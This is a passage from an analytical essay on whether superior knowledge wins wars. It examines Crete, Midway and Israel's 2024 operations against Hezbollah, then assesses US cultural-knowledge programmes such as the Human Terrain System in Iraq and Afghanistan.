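German intelligence, meanwhile, was terrible. Early reports had put the garrison at about 5,000 and predicted the Cretans would be friendly. The paratroopers dropped on top of prepared infantry and armed villagers, and thousands of them died. The Germans suffered heavily for their ignorance but still won, which is the pattern the argument from the conquistadors depends on.

Historians disagree about why the better-informed side lost. In *Intelligence in War*, Keegan uses the battle of Crete to argue that foreknowledge does not save a defender who lacks strength. Many of Freyberg's men had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy equipment. They had few radios or tanks, and the last British fighters left the day before the landing. The German air force could attack almost anything that moved by day.

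Antony Beevor, in *Crete: The Battle and the Resistance* (1991), puts much of the blame for the loss of Crete on how Freyberg read the decrypts. The decrypts also mentioned troops coming by sea, and Freyberg took this for a major invasion, so he kept good troops watching the coast. The Germans had only two convoys of small boats, and the Royal Navy scattered one and turned back the other. On the first night the battalion commander at Maleme, who had lost touch with his forward companies, withdrew from the hill above the airfield. The next night a counter-attack started hours late, partly because one battalion had to stay near the coast until another relieved it. By then German transport aircraft were using the runway.

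Freyberg's son Paul gave a different explanation in a biography of his father published the same year. He wrote that his father had wanted to strengthen Maleme but had orders never to act on decrypts alone, in case the Germans guessed their source. Other historians doubt that such an order stopped him from doing so. Still, British commanders had to protect the secret, as any state must when it has broken an enemy's cipher.

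The fighting at the other two airfields counts against the simplest version of Keegan's view. The defenders at Rethymno and Heraklion were as short of aircraft and equipment as those at Maleme, yet they beat off the paratroopers and held their ground until the island was already lost. So the garrison was not hopelessly weak on the first day, and the landing might well have failed if the British had held Maleme. Even then, they might still not have been able to keep Crete. The navy lost three cruisers and six destroyers around the island, mostly to air attack, and every supply ship would have faced the same risk. Freyberg's reading of the decrypts may therefore have decided the battle for Maleme, but the Germans' command of the air would probably have decided the island's fate eventually. The two-site example in the previous section treated the defender's strength as a single number, whereas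 on Crete it depended on the airfield and on how long the defence had to last.

### Midway, 1942

American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, under Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. By May 1942 they knew a large operation was coming against a place the Japanese called AF. Rochefort thought AF was Midway, but some officers in Washington disagreed. So the base at Midway, on instructions sent by undersea cable, radioed in plain English that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Americans decrypted a Japanese message saying AF was short of water.

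Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, trusted Rochefort's intelligence enough to risk his carriers on it. He recalled two of them from the South Pacific. A third, the *Yorktown*, had returned from the Battle of the Coral Sea with damage that some estimates said would take three months to repair, but dockyard workers got her back to sea in about three days. Nimitz also stationed ships at the remote atoll where Japanese flying boats were to refuel on their way to scout Pearl Harbor, which prevented the flight. The Japanese submarines assigned to spot his carriers reached their positions after the carriers had passed.

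Three American carriers thus met four Japanese ones. The two carrier forces had roughly equal numbers of aircraft, and the Americans had more on Midway itself. Without the *Yorktown*, the odds would have been much worse. Nimitz knew from codebreaking that she was needed within days, so he had her patched up in three days rather than thoroughly repaired over three months.

Luck played a part. The lost dive-bombers found the Japanese fleet because their leader followed a lone destroyer that was hurrying back after hunting an American submarine. *Shattered Sword* (2005), by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, makes the American success look somewhat less improbable. The earlier American attacks failed, but they kept the Japanese carriers turning and launching fighters all morning, which hindered them from preparing their own strike. Because the Americans had many squadrons in the ambush, they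 had many chances to get lucky. The codebreakers were lucky too. The Japanese had put off a change of codebook, and the new one came into use only days before the battle, after the Americans had read what they needed.

The Americans also kept their advantage after a press leak. On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story from which a careful reader could have worked out that the United States had read Japanese signals, but Japan does not seem to have noticed.

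Japan lost all four carriers and the United States lost the *Yorktown*. The battle was a huge tactical success for the United States and contributed to its strategic success, but the war lasted three more years. American shipyards completed more than a dozen new large carriers before it ended. An American defeat at Midway would have been a disaster for the people involved, but it would probably have delayed American victory rather than prevented it.

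### Hezbollah, 2024

While Israeli officers were misreading Hamas, Israeli intelligence had deeply infiltrated Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party that Iran supports. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had secretly arranged to manufacture or supply both with explosives inside. The blasts killed about 40 people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Israel had already killed many of Hezbollah's senior commanders when its aircraft killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in his underground headquarters in Beirut on 27 September.

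The pagers gave Israel more than information. Israel knew who would carry the devices because it had supplied them, and the same access let it attack the people carrying them. In most conflicts, a side that learns where the enemy is must still send forces or weapons there.

Israel's pager operation against Hezbollah worked at every stage, and the immediate gain was very large. Hezbollah had said it would keep firing until the war in Gaza ended, but in November 2024 it accepted a ceasefire without that condition. Israel could use the pagers only once, however, because Hezbollah could stop using them afterwards. Press reports at the time suggested that Israel set them off when it did because Hezbollah members had become suspicious.

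The political result is much less clear. Israel wanted the residents of its north to live there without being threatened by Hezbollah, but large-scale fighting resumed on 2 March 2026, during a wider war with Iran. Lebanese authorities say that Israeli attacks since then have killed more than 4,300 people and displaced more than a million (Arab News, *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*). On 26 June Israel and Lebanon signed a framework agreement that provides for a gradual Israeli withdrawal and Hezbollah's disarmament. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called it a first step towards peace (Finley, Sewell and Lidman, 2026, *Israel and Lebanon sign framework agreement with US in 'first step'*).

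*The Israel-Lebanon framework agreement explained* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) reports that Hezbollah rejected the agreement outright and warned that enforcing it could push Lebanon towards civil war. A week earlier, the movement had claimed a US-Iran peace deal as a "great victory" (DW, *Lebanon*, 2026). *Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes Hezbollah's fighters reorganising and gathering their own intelligence. At the end of November 2026, more than two years after the pagers exploded, Israel was still bombing southern Lebanon and occupying parts of it.

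Hezbollah came out of 2024 much weaker, and nobody knows how the 2026 war would have gone against the Hezbollah of 2023, so none of this makes the operation a strategic failure. Israel's knowledge of Hezbollah's members and supply chains let it cripple the group for a time, but that knowledge did not give the Lebanese government the power to disarm Hezbollah, nor did it stop Iran and many Lebanese Shia from supporting the group.

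### Four explanations

Students of intelligence have offered several general explanations for results like these. The table sets out the features on which they differ.

| Case | How specific the knowledge was | Did leaders act on it? | Force where it mattered | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza border, 2023 | Method and targets, no date | No | Too little, with plenty elsewhere | Hamas overran the border |
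| Crete, 1941 | Method, targets and date | Yes, but partly misread | Disputed | Germany took the island |
| Midway, 1942 | Target, date and main forces | Yes | Just enough | Japan lost four carriers |
| Hezbollah, 2024 | Members, equipment and hiding places | Yes | Ample | Hezbollah lost its leadership |

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), distinguished signals, which are clues to what the enemy will do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. American officers in 1941 had plenty of signals, she argued, but could pick them out only after the attack. Her account fits the SIM cards, which the agents had good reason to take for noise, but not Jericho Wall, because a 40-page plan on a general's desk is not a faint clue. Wohlstetter could answer that people notice signals that match what they already expect, and Israeli officers expected Hamas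 to stay quiet. That is probably true, but it explains the failure by the officers' beliefs rather than the amount of noise, in which case collecting more intelligence would not have helped.

Richard Betts was more pessimistic in a 1978 article subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable". He thought that most failures happen when leaders interpret ambiguous evidence, and that every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts issue warnings more readily, leaders get used to false alarms. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the enemy. Appointing an official devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that everyone ignores. Israel's experience supports the last point. After 1973 its military intelligence set up a unit to challenge the prevailing view. In September 2023 "red teams" re-examined the assumption that Hamas was deterred, and largely agreed with it.

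The army now says it will prepare for what enemies can do rather than what they seem to intend, and review its scenarios every six months. Betts would expect this to be costly and to fade as the threat seems more remote. His argument shows that some failures are inevitable, but not that this one was. Stationing a few more companies on the Gaza border would have been a modest precaution.

*Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Erik Dahl, 2013) argues that warning succeeds when it is precise and the leaders who receive it are receptive. Broad strategic warnings are common and rarely change what anyone does. Dahl contrasts Midway with Pearl Harbor, and his theory also fits October 2023, when the warning lacked a date and the leaders were not receptive. The theory risks being circular, because historians tend to call a leader receptive when he acted on a warning and was right. The water plant trick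 also suggests that the two conditions partly overlap, since Rochefort made his superiors more receptive by making his warning more precise. Crete falls outside the theory, which explains how states avoid surprise, because Freyberg lost even though the landing did not surprise him.

Keegan and David Kahn hold that intelligence is secondary to force, and they are at least half right about Crete. Their view is harder to apply to Midway, where knowledge and strength each made the other more effective, so ranking them makes little sense.

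Kahn also argued, in *An Historical Theory of Intelligence* (2001), that intelligence is essential to defence but only an optional help to attack, because a defender has to know where the attacker has chosen to strike. If he is right, this matters a great deal for premise 4, which is about an attacker. It would explain how the Germans on Crete and the conquistadors could succeed while knowing so little. The defender held the plan in three of the four cases here, so these cases may overstate how much knowledge matters to an attacker. The exception is Hezbollah, where the attack could not have happened without knowledge. Perhaps an attacker needs less knowledge to hit something, but a lot to hit precisely the people who could hit back.

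### Did codebreaking shorten the Second World War?

The strongest reply to Keegan and Kahn comes from historians who credit Allied codebreaking with shortening the Second World War. One of them, Harry Hinsley, worked at Bletchley Park and later led the team that wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. In a 1993 lecture in Cambridge, he estimated that without the decrypts the war would have lasted about two years longer, and possibly four. He argued that German submarines would have sunk many more ships in the Atlantic, the campaign in North Africa would have lasted longer, and the Allies could not have landed in Normandy in 1944.

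This estimate is counterfactual, and parts of it are disputable. The United States would have had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 even without the work at Bletchley Park, and Germany probably would not have fought on for years after that. The Soviet army was also destroying German divisions on a large scale without relying mainly on British decrypts.

In the Battle of the Atlantic, Allied codebreakers lost access to German submarine signals and later recovered it, but other changes in the same period make it hard to tell how much the decrypts contributed. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a more complicated cipher machine, and Bletchley Park could not read their signals for about ten months. Sinkings of Allied ships rose sharply, but much of the rise came off the American coast, where ships were sailing without escorts, and Germany also had more submarines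 at sea. In May 1943 the Allies sank around 40 submarines, and the German commander withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. By then the Allies were reading the signals again, but they also had better radar, small aircraft carriers to protect convoys, and patrol aircraft with a longer range. German codebreakers were meanwhile reading an Allied convoy cipher, as they had for much of the previous year.

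Hinsley's claim is compatible with Keegan's if neither is taken further than the evidence supports, because Hinsley argued about how long the war lasted and Keegan about what decided who won. Ending the war two years sooner would have saved millions of lives, even if the same side would have won the longer war. The Allies also had the shipyards, aircraft factories and armies to act on intelligence month after month. Japan and Germany read some Allied signals too, but gained much less from them.

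### Hindsight, secrecy and small numbers

Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them who had won. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know. Investigators reading Jericho Wall after the massacre are in the same position. They rarely count the other alarming documents that reached the same people and came to nothing, and without that count, nobody can say how unreasonable it was to dismiss this one.

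Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. The British government kept the Enigma decrypts secret until the 1970s, so for almost thirty years historians explained Allied victories without them. The official New Zealand history of Crete, published in 1953, had to assess Freyberg's defence without mentioning that he had received the German plan. Similar secrets may well be missing from accounts of more recent victories and some recent defeats.

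Four cases are also very few, and they differ in almost everything besides knowledge. The closest to a controlled comparison is Israel in 2023 and 2024, when the same army faced two neighbouring movements, Hamas and then Hezbollah, a year apart. But Israel was defending against Hamas and attacking Hezbollah, and it had spent far longer preparing for Hezbollah.

Hamas came close to attacking Israel in the spring of 2023. By Zitun's account, it postponed the attack so that its elite force could train further. Other press reports say that Hamas noticed changes in how Israeli troops were deployed, feared an informer and called the attack off. If those reports are right, Israeli vigilance prevented an attack that April, although the army considered the episode a false alarm.

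## United States cultural programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan

During its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States tried to understand the societies it was fighting in, whereas Jericho Wall and the Bletchley Park decrypts revealed an adversary's plans. American forces toppled both governments within weeks, in 2001 and 2003, and then fought insurgents they could seldom identify, in countries whose languages few of them spoke. This was counterinsurgency, a campaign by a government or occupier against an armed movement that lives among the population. As it went badly, officers and officials blamed their ignorance of that population, and the Army hired social scientists to remedy it.

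These programmes are closer to a trial of premise 4 than any battle is, because they added knowledge to an army that already had plenty of weapons and money. But nobody designed them as a trial, and they taught the army mostly about the local population, which both sides were trying to win over, and only indirectly about the insurgents.

### McFate's diagnosis

The anthropologist Montgomery McFate made the best-known case for cultural knowledge in a 2005 article, *The Military Utility of Understanding Adversary Culture*. She argued that ignorance of Iraqi culture was doing damage at every level, from national policy down to checkpoints. Her main example of bad policy was the 2003 decision to purge members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party from public jobs. American planners had expected the Iraqi state to keep working without its leaders. McFate thought they had overlooked the tribes, which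 took over as the state fell apart, and that the tribal networks of the humiliated Sunni minority became the backbone of the insurgency. At checkpoints, she wrote, soldiers held out an arm with the palm flat to signal drivers to stop, but Iraqis took it as a welcome.

These two mistakes have little in common. A soldier who learns about the gesture can switch to a different one that day, and fewer drivers will be killed. The purge, however, was ordered against advice. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad reportedly told Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, that it would drive tens of thousands of Ba'athists underground. So at least one well-placed American had roughly the knowledge that McFate found missing, but he could not stop the purge because the decision was not his.

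Her diagnosis was soon widely shared. Cline (2017), in *From Cultural Intelligence to Cultural Understanding*, notes that virtually every report on the problems in Iraq and Afghanistan mentioned a lack of cultural understanding. Freedberg (2013), in *’10 Years Of Abject Failure’*, attributes the previous decade's failures to the same cause and reports what Army, Marine and special operations leaders planned to do about it. Such wide agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because after any unsuccessful war in a foreign country, someone can name a local custom or feud that the intervening forces failed to understand. Officers may well prefer that explanation to one that blames the war's aims or their own conduct of it.

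### How the Human Terrain System worked

"Human terrain" is the US Army's term for the people of an area and their social, political and economic relations. The Army first tried to map it with a database. In April 2005 a Pentagon effort against roadside bombs began collecting social data in Diyala province, north-east of Baghdad, for the brigade stationed there. Sims reports in *The Human Terrain System*, a 2015 history based largely on interviews, that the project proved unworkable because the Iraqi researchers did not report their findings accurately. The brigade's headquarters was also already overwhelmed with information, and its staff had no time for another database. Steve Fondacaro, the colonel who led the counter-bomb task force in Iraq, recommended sending experts instead. He and McFate later ran the programme that did this.

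*Human Terrain System* (2006), a concept paper by Jacob Kipp and colleagues at an Army research office in Kansas, presented the scheme as a remedy for brigade commanders' lack of cultural knowledge. In June 2006 the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation approved $20.4 million for a two-year trial with five teams. The first team, of five people, joined a brigade of about 3,000 at Khost in eastern Afghanistan on 7 February 2007.

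Fondacaro had wanted the trial's two years to learn how to recruit, train and use such a team, since no one had built one before, but demand overtook the trial almost immediately. Commanders liked what they heard of the first team, and within a year the Pentagon's requirement grew to 26 teams, one for every brigade and division in both countries. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) puts the peak at 31 teams. The annual budget had reached $135 million by 2012.

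A team had five to nine members. Its leader was usually a serving or retired officer. The other members were one or two social scientists, several research analysts who gathered information in the field, and one or two research managers who looked after the data and any secret material. The teams interviewed villagers and officials, mostly through interpreters hired by other units, and wrote profiles of communities and their leaders. They also advised on aid projects, told soldiers how to behave as guests, joined meetings with sheikhs and local councils, and answered questions from the brigade's officers. Analysts in the United States did background research for them.

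The teams' reports went directly to the brigade staff, who could use them when drawing up options for the commander. According to Sims, two members of a Baghdad team, Peter Pierce and Robert Kerr, claimed that their team produced 80 per cent of their brigade's reports on contacts with civilians. That shows how heavily the brigade relied on the team, but not whether the reports were right or changed any decisions. The teams were also supposed to stay on when brigades finished their tours and took most of their local knowledge home. Price thinks the teams provided some continuity, despite constant turnover among their own members.

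The programme had its own software, the Mapping the Human Terrain Toolkit, to store the research and let units map the society around them. The software was cumbersome and could not exchange data with the Army's main intelligence system or with Palantir, the commercial package that the Marines used. An intelligence officer looking up a village in their usual system would therefore not have found a team's report on it, and some knowledge got no further than the first link in the chain from information to victory.

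The last teams left Afghanistan in 2014, and the programme closed that September. The Army said commanders there no longer needed the advice. An office of six people in Kansas kept the programme's library. Vanden Brook's *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program* puts the total cost at $726 million or more, and other accounts give almost $800 million.

### What commanders thought of their teams

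Nobody measured the Human Terrain teams' effect on the fighting, and Sims doubts that anyone could have. Evaluators interviewed commanders instead. Congress ordered one of these evaluations in 2009, after the House Armed Services Committee heard what it called anecdotal evidence of the programme's benefits (*HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System*, Small Wars Journal, 2009).

| Evaluators | Whom they asked | What they concluded |
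|---|---|---|
| West Point faculty, 2008 | Commanders in Iraq, some of whom had no team | Commanders and staffs valued the alternative perspective |
| Center for Naval Analyses, 2010 | Commanders, in the review Congress ordered | Most commanders valued their teams; the Pentagon had too few people with the necessary skills |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2011 | 19 commanders, on teams in Afghanistan | Most commanders valued their teams |
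| National Defense University, 2013 | Nine commanders, plus the earlier evaluators' results | A large majority of all the commanders valued their teams |

Michael Davies, a co-author of the National Defense University book, summarised these results on E-International Relations in 2013. Many commanders had wanted more teams, and some wanted one in every company. He replied to critics in *Institutional Failure* (Davies 2016), writing that the "overwhelming majority" of commanders found their teams useful.

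The four results are less independent than they appear, because the last group of evaluators pooled its own interviews with those of the other three. The samples were also small, and the largest by far was the 19 commanders whom the Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed. If 15 of them had approved of their teams, the share among all commanders could easily have been anywhere from a little over half to more than nine in ten, even if the 19 had been a random sample.

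The commanders who commented on the programme were not a random sample, and they had reasons to be polite. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and General David Petraeus both backed it in public, and Sims thinks this would have influenced what senior officers said about it. Price takes the commanders' steady support, despite the programme's cost, as a sign that it filled important gaps. But the programme had its own budget, so officers could ask for another team without giving up other resources, such as a helicopter.

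Team members judged their own teams more harshly than the commanders did. They may have been modest, or frustrated with their many bad colleagues. They may also have known how thin the findings were because they had done the interviews. A commander could tell whether a briefing was interesting and whether his staff got on with the social scientist, but he could hardly tell whether the briefing was true unless he had another source on the same village.

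Some individual successes are more convincing than the approval figures because they show how a fact changed a decision. One team member in Afghanistan followed a network of irrigation workers, found that a district's economy depended on them, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the irrigation. Another discovered that the unit's purchases of material for a base were raising local prices so much that people thought the Americans were trying to starve them. Both findings led to changes across the command, although neither researcher was an expert on Afghanistan.

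The same book was much more negative about the programme as a whole, concluding that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". Davies complains that Vanden Brook quoted this line out of context to suggest that the teams were useless. Davies is right that the line does not show this. The book's two findings are consistent because a few people can be tactically useful to the officer they work for without having any visible strategic effect on a war.

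Performance varied widely between teams. Davies blames vague instructions, unqualified members and bad leaders. One leader insisted on taking the credit for his team's good work, and one social scientist treated teammates as personal assistants. A good team could also shrink to a single person as members went home. Commanders also affected the results. Some cared only about killing insurgents and asked the teams to help find them, which the teams refused to do. Others sent them round villages to take a census, but the teams were far too small for the job. One commander compared this to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire". Price adds that members often did better work when a brigade split them among its smaller units than when they stayed together and quarrelled.

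### The claim from Khost

The most striking figure in the programme's favour came from its first posting, in Khost. In October 2007 the *New York Times* reported that Colonel Martin Schweitzer, the brigade commander there, estimated that combat operations in his area had fallen by 60 per cent since the team arrived. Testifying to Congress the following April, he put the fall at 60 to 70 per cent. He said that the team's grasp of tribal politics had helped to calm feuds, which left his soldiers more time to improve security, health care and education. The estimate reached Washington just as the Army was deciding how many teams it wanted, and did much to bring about the programme's expansion.

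Schweitzer was counting his own side's combat operations, which a commander can reduce by ordering fewer. The decline was a real success if he launched fewer because villages had become friendlier, but the number would also have fallen if he had simply come to prefer other methods. Insurgent attacks would have been a better measure, though an imperfect one, because insurgents also attack less in places they already control.

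Several other things had changed at about the same time. The brigade had only just arrived when the team joined it, so any comparison with the period before the team also involves a different brigade and commander. In early 2007 the United States roughly doubled its combat brigades in eastern Afghanistan, which gave each of them a smaller area to cover. In Khost, small groups of soldiers moved out of the main base to live beside district government offices. The military spent heavily on roads and schools there, and the province had an energetic governor who worked well with the Americans.

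Suppose, for illustration, that the previous brigade had mounted 100 operations in a comparable period and Schweitzer's mounted 40. If the extra troops, new outposts, aid and governor would have reduced the number to 50 without the team, then the team accounts for 10 of the 60 fewer operations, but if they would have made no difference, it accounts for all 60. Neither Schweitzer nor those who quoted him could know which was closer to the truth.

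Five people seem unlikely to have caused most of the fall across an entire brigade's area. They were also unusually able. One was a West Point graduate with master's-level training in anthropology, and another was an Army captain of Iranian origin who spoke Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages. Later teams rarely had anyone comparable. The calm did not last, and in June 2008 the American general commanding in eastern Afghanistan reported that attacks there had risen by about 40 per cent in a year. A month earlier, a roadside bomb in Khost had killed Michael Bhatia, one of the team's social scientists.

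By most accounts, the team did give the brigade good advice. Sims describes interviews in the summer of 2007 that helped officers plan an offensive against the Taliban in the Andar district of Ghazni province. But the 60 per cent figure is too weak to support the conclusions that the programme's supporters draw from it.

### Why the teams did not achieve more

Even defenders of the programme admit that it hired badly. *Turnaround* (Green, 2015) describes hiring standards that "ranged from minimal to nonexistent". Contractors hired many people at high salaries without interviewing them, and sent a mixture of excellent and hopeless candidates to war. In 2009 a change in the legal status of contractors in Iraq forced the Army to turn 150 team members into government employees within months, and more than a third of the deployed workforce resigned. Some of those who stayed did very little but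 claimed to work over twelve hours a day, seven days a week.

Green argues that the programme recovered. A new director took over in 2010, introduced rules on hiring, pay and travel, and dismissed more than a dozen people. The share of recruits who dropped out in training fell by 61 per cent, and Army auditors were satisfied with the programme by 2014. Green had been one of its human resources managers, and his evidence is about administration. It shows that the organisation had learned to hire people and pay them correctly, but not whether the brigades then understood Afghanistan any better. The evaluators had done most of their interviews before 2012, and Green thinks the quality of the staff had greatly improved by that year.

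Better management could not have solved the shortage of suitable people. The programme wanted researchers who had done fieldwork in a particular part of Iraq or Afghanistan, spoke the language, and were fit enough to go on patrol. Sims points out that American universities had hardly any such people. The planners hoped to find ten social scientists with doctorates for the first five teams, and soon they needed people for 26 teams.

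Many anthropologists refused to work with the programme. In 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association called it "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". Critics argued that villagers could not freely decline an interview with someone who arrived with an armed patrol, and that the brigade might use their answers to choose whom to kill. They also feared that people would mistake later researchers for spies. Fondacaro replied that the critics wanted proof that nobody could ever use the teams' work for targeting, and that most of the great works of anthropology would fail that standard.

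His reply does not fully answer the objection, since most anthropologists do not hand their field notes to a combat brigade. The programme also became harder to distinguish from espionage over time. Its founders had wanted to publish openly and work with universities, but after 2010 the programme restricted access to almost all its written work and classified much of it as secret. The Human Terrain System's *HTS Director's Message* describes the programme as "an intelligence enabling capability".

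The boycott probably kept some good recruits out of the programme, and the Center for Naval Analyses found very few anthropologists in it. But this probably does not explain much of the result. Even if anthropologists had been enthusiastic, universities had too few regional experts to staff 26 teams, and the irrigation and inflation cases suggest that a curious, persistent person without regional training could do the work well.

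Ben Connable, a Marine officer who had run his service's cultural intelligence programme, thought the Human Terrain Teams were a mistake. In *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009), he argues that the military needed to teach its own troops, staffs and intelligence officers about foreign cultures, and that the expensive teams drew effort away from this. A brigade that relies on civilians for its understanding loses it when they leave. Connable was probably wrong about the money, because the programme cost at most $135 million a year, when the United States was spending something like $100 billion a year on the war in Afghanistan. He may have been right about attention, since a general who had been given a team could feel that he had dealt with culture. Davies answers that the military had no comparable people of its own in 2007 and needed them at once. The Army did have specialists called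 foreign area officers, but each took about three years to train.

Unlike Connable, Gian Gentile, an Army colonel and historian who had commanded a battalion in Baghdad, doubted that cultural knowledge was worth having. He shared Connable's worry about the military's own skills, but he dismissed the idea that civilian intellectuals could help to win such wars, and argued more broadly that clever counterinsurgency tactics cannot rescue a bad strategy. Davies fairly complains that Gentile's evidence against the teams was one former member's online biography, but Gentile's broader point does not depend on it.

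The sociologist Paul Joseph, who interviewed team members in Afghanistan, similarly concluded in *"Soft" Counterinsurgency* (2014) that the programme failed because it did not alter the strategy of the war. A team could tell a brigade which elder to see about a road, but it could not change anything by telling Washington that the Afghan government was too corrupt for many people to want to defend it. Price accepts that the teams could never have rescued a flawed strategy, but thinks they were useful to the units they served.

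A small incident in Helmand province in 2011 illustrates Joseph's case. Ryan Evans, a member of the programme, was with a British patrol that crossed a wheat field to avoid the footpaths, where insurgents might have buried bombs. When they came out, an angry Afghan shouted that the British had told the farmer to grow wheat instead of opium poppies and were now walking through his wheat. Evans and the soldiers understood his complaint, but they could have avoided the field only by risking the footpaths or staying out of the village.

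Joseph's explanation seems the most important of these because it would hold even if the others did not. A well-managed programme full of anthropologists would still have had the same place in the chain of command. This does not show that knowledge was irrelevant, because Joseph's argument concerns knowledge given to brigade commanders, who could not change the war's aims. The same kind of knowledge might have been much more useful to officials who had the authority to change them.

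### "Fixing Intel" and the AfPak Hands

In January 2010 Michael Flynn, the general in charge of intelligence for the coalition in Afghanistan, publicly attacked his own profession in *Fixing Intel*, which he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a Marine captain, and Paul Batchelor of the Defense Intelligence Agency. They claimed that after eight years of war American intelligence was only marginally relevant to the strategy, and that intelligence officers knew a lot about insurgent cells but very little about landowners, local economies, or who had influence over whom. *Fixing Intel* quotes an operations officer who said his unit's understanding of its surroundings was "no more than fingernail deep".

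Flynn and his co-authors thought that much of the missing knowledge already existed and that the main failure was in passing it on. Patrols, aid workers and officers in remote districts had picked it up, but it seldom reached the analysts above them, who were mostly studying bomb networks. They proposed sending analysts round the districts like reporters and collecting the results in information centres open to aid agencies and allies as well as soldiers. Their account makes it harder to say whether "the United States" understood Afghanistan, since a sergeant in Helmand might know which police chief was robbing people while the general who paid the police did not.

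The paper's account of the problem is somewhat credible because Flynn was describing the failures of an organisation he led. His remedy is harder to judge. Davies reports that in one unit, soldiers gathered basic local information and a Human Terrain Team developed it into deeper assessments, and that this worked. But the centres opened while tens of thousands of additional American troops were arriving, so any improvement in 2010 or 2011 has the same alternative explanations as the improvement in Khost.

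A longer-term programme, AfPak Hands, began in 2009 under Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officers learned Dari, Pashto or Urdu and signed up to alternate for several years between tours in Afghanistan or Pakistan and related jobs at home. This was closer to what Connable wanted, because the knowledge stayed in the military and each officer could build on earlier tours. But many complained that they hardly used the language in their posts, and that leaving the normal career path hurt their chances of promotion.

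The Washington think tank CSBA calls the programme well intentioned but says it force-fed officers a complicated history "after decades of malnourishment". The first of these officers reached Afghanistan more than eight years into the war. By then the United States had long since chosen its Afghan allies, and many of those it had enriched were the strongmen Afghans most resented.

### Knowledge that failed, or knowledge never acquired

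In August 2021, the month the Taliban retook Kabul, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction published *What We Need to Learn*. The office had audited the reconstruction effort, which cost about $145 billion, for over a decade. One of the report's seven lessons was that the US government did not understand the Afghan context. Officials had promoted formal courts although Afghans settled 80 to 90 per cent of their disputes informally, and had given power to men who preyed on the population. Every agency also suffered what the Inspector General called "annual lobotomies", losing knowledge as staff rotated home.

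If that is right, the United States never knew Afghan society better than the Taliban did. The Taliban had grown up with the languages and feuds that American officers were trying to learn from briefings. The side that knew the country better won, so the war cannot count as a case of superior knowledge failing. It only weakly supports premise 4, though, because the Taliban also had a refuge in Pakistan and, unlike the Americans, did not intend to leave.

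But the Inspector General also observed that some of the mistakes came from disregarding information that may have been available. The same thing happened in the Ba'ath purge, when the people in charge did not act on existing knowledge. Teachers and interpreters are needed when an army lacks knowledge, but an army that ignores what it already knows would probably ignore them too.

*Lost in Translation* (Sansom, 2014) recounts a conversation that a journalist filmed in 2008 in Mangritay, an Afghan village near the Pakistani border. An American patrol had come to ask about rocket attacks. An elder said the area had no security and pointed to the ridge the Taliban were probably coming from, but the interpreter told the patrol that everything was fine. The elder then compared the Taliban to the ants that villagers cannot stop from stealing their wheat. He said the Taliban would still be there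 after the Americans left and would kill anyone who had helped them. The interpreter passed on almost none of this. The patrol leader walked away swearing, and a week later more rockets came from the same area.

Sansom concludes that the patrol needed better language skills and more cultural training. A competent interpreter would have told the patrol what the elder said about the ridge, tactical knowledge that might have stopped the next rockets. He would also have told them that the villagers dared not help an army that was going to leave. That was a strategic problem that many Americans already knew about, and the patrol leader could not have solved it by understanding the villagers better.

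In a few places, an American did acquire deep local knowledge. Carter Malkasian, a State Department officer who spoke fluent Pashto, spent about two years from 2009 in Garmser, a district of Helmand, and wrote a detailed history of its politics, *War Comes to Garmser* (2013). With a large force of Marines nearby, the district became one of the quieter parts of the province. After the Marines left, the Taliban retook most of it. His knowledge seems to have helped for as long as there were troops to back it up. However, this is only one district, and when a district becomes quiet, a skilled adviser tends to get more credit than a battalion of Marines.

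Evaluators needed to measure what officers knew to distinguish the effects of ignorance from those of weakness. Before a brigade arrested a strongman or opened a market, its staff could have written down how they expected people in the district to react, and an evaluator could have checked the forecast three months later. The evaluator could then have compared units with similar numbers of troops in similar districts. If the units that forecast well did much better than those that forecast badly, lack of knowledge was holding units back, but if they did no better, the problem lay elsewhere. If units with Human Terrain Teams forecast no better than units without them, the teams had not supplied much knowledge, and their record could not be used to judge what knowledge could have achieved.

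The Army could also have measured how much its Human Terrain Teams helped. In 2007 it had only a handful of teams and a requirement for 26, so most brigades would have to wait for one. If it had chosen the first brigades by lottery, it could have compared them with those still waiting.

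## Statistical studies of local knowledge and data in counterinsurgency

The US Army never held such a lottery, so researchers have looked for comparisons that arose by accident during wars. Counterinsurgency offers many because it consists largely of small, similar events, such as village searches, air strikes and aid projects, and armies record when and where they happen.

One such event shows very little. If soldiers search a village and attacks nearby fall by half, the attacks might have fallen anyway, because armies tend to search villages after a bad month, and a more ordinary month often follows a bad one. A researcher can estimate the effect of searches by comparing the change in attacks near a hundred searched villages with the change near a hundred similar villages that soldiers left alone. But if commanders' reasons for choosing villages also affect later violence, the two groups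 were not really similar.

### Chechen and Russian sweeps

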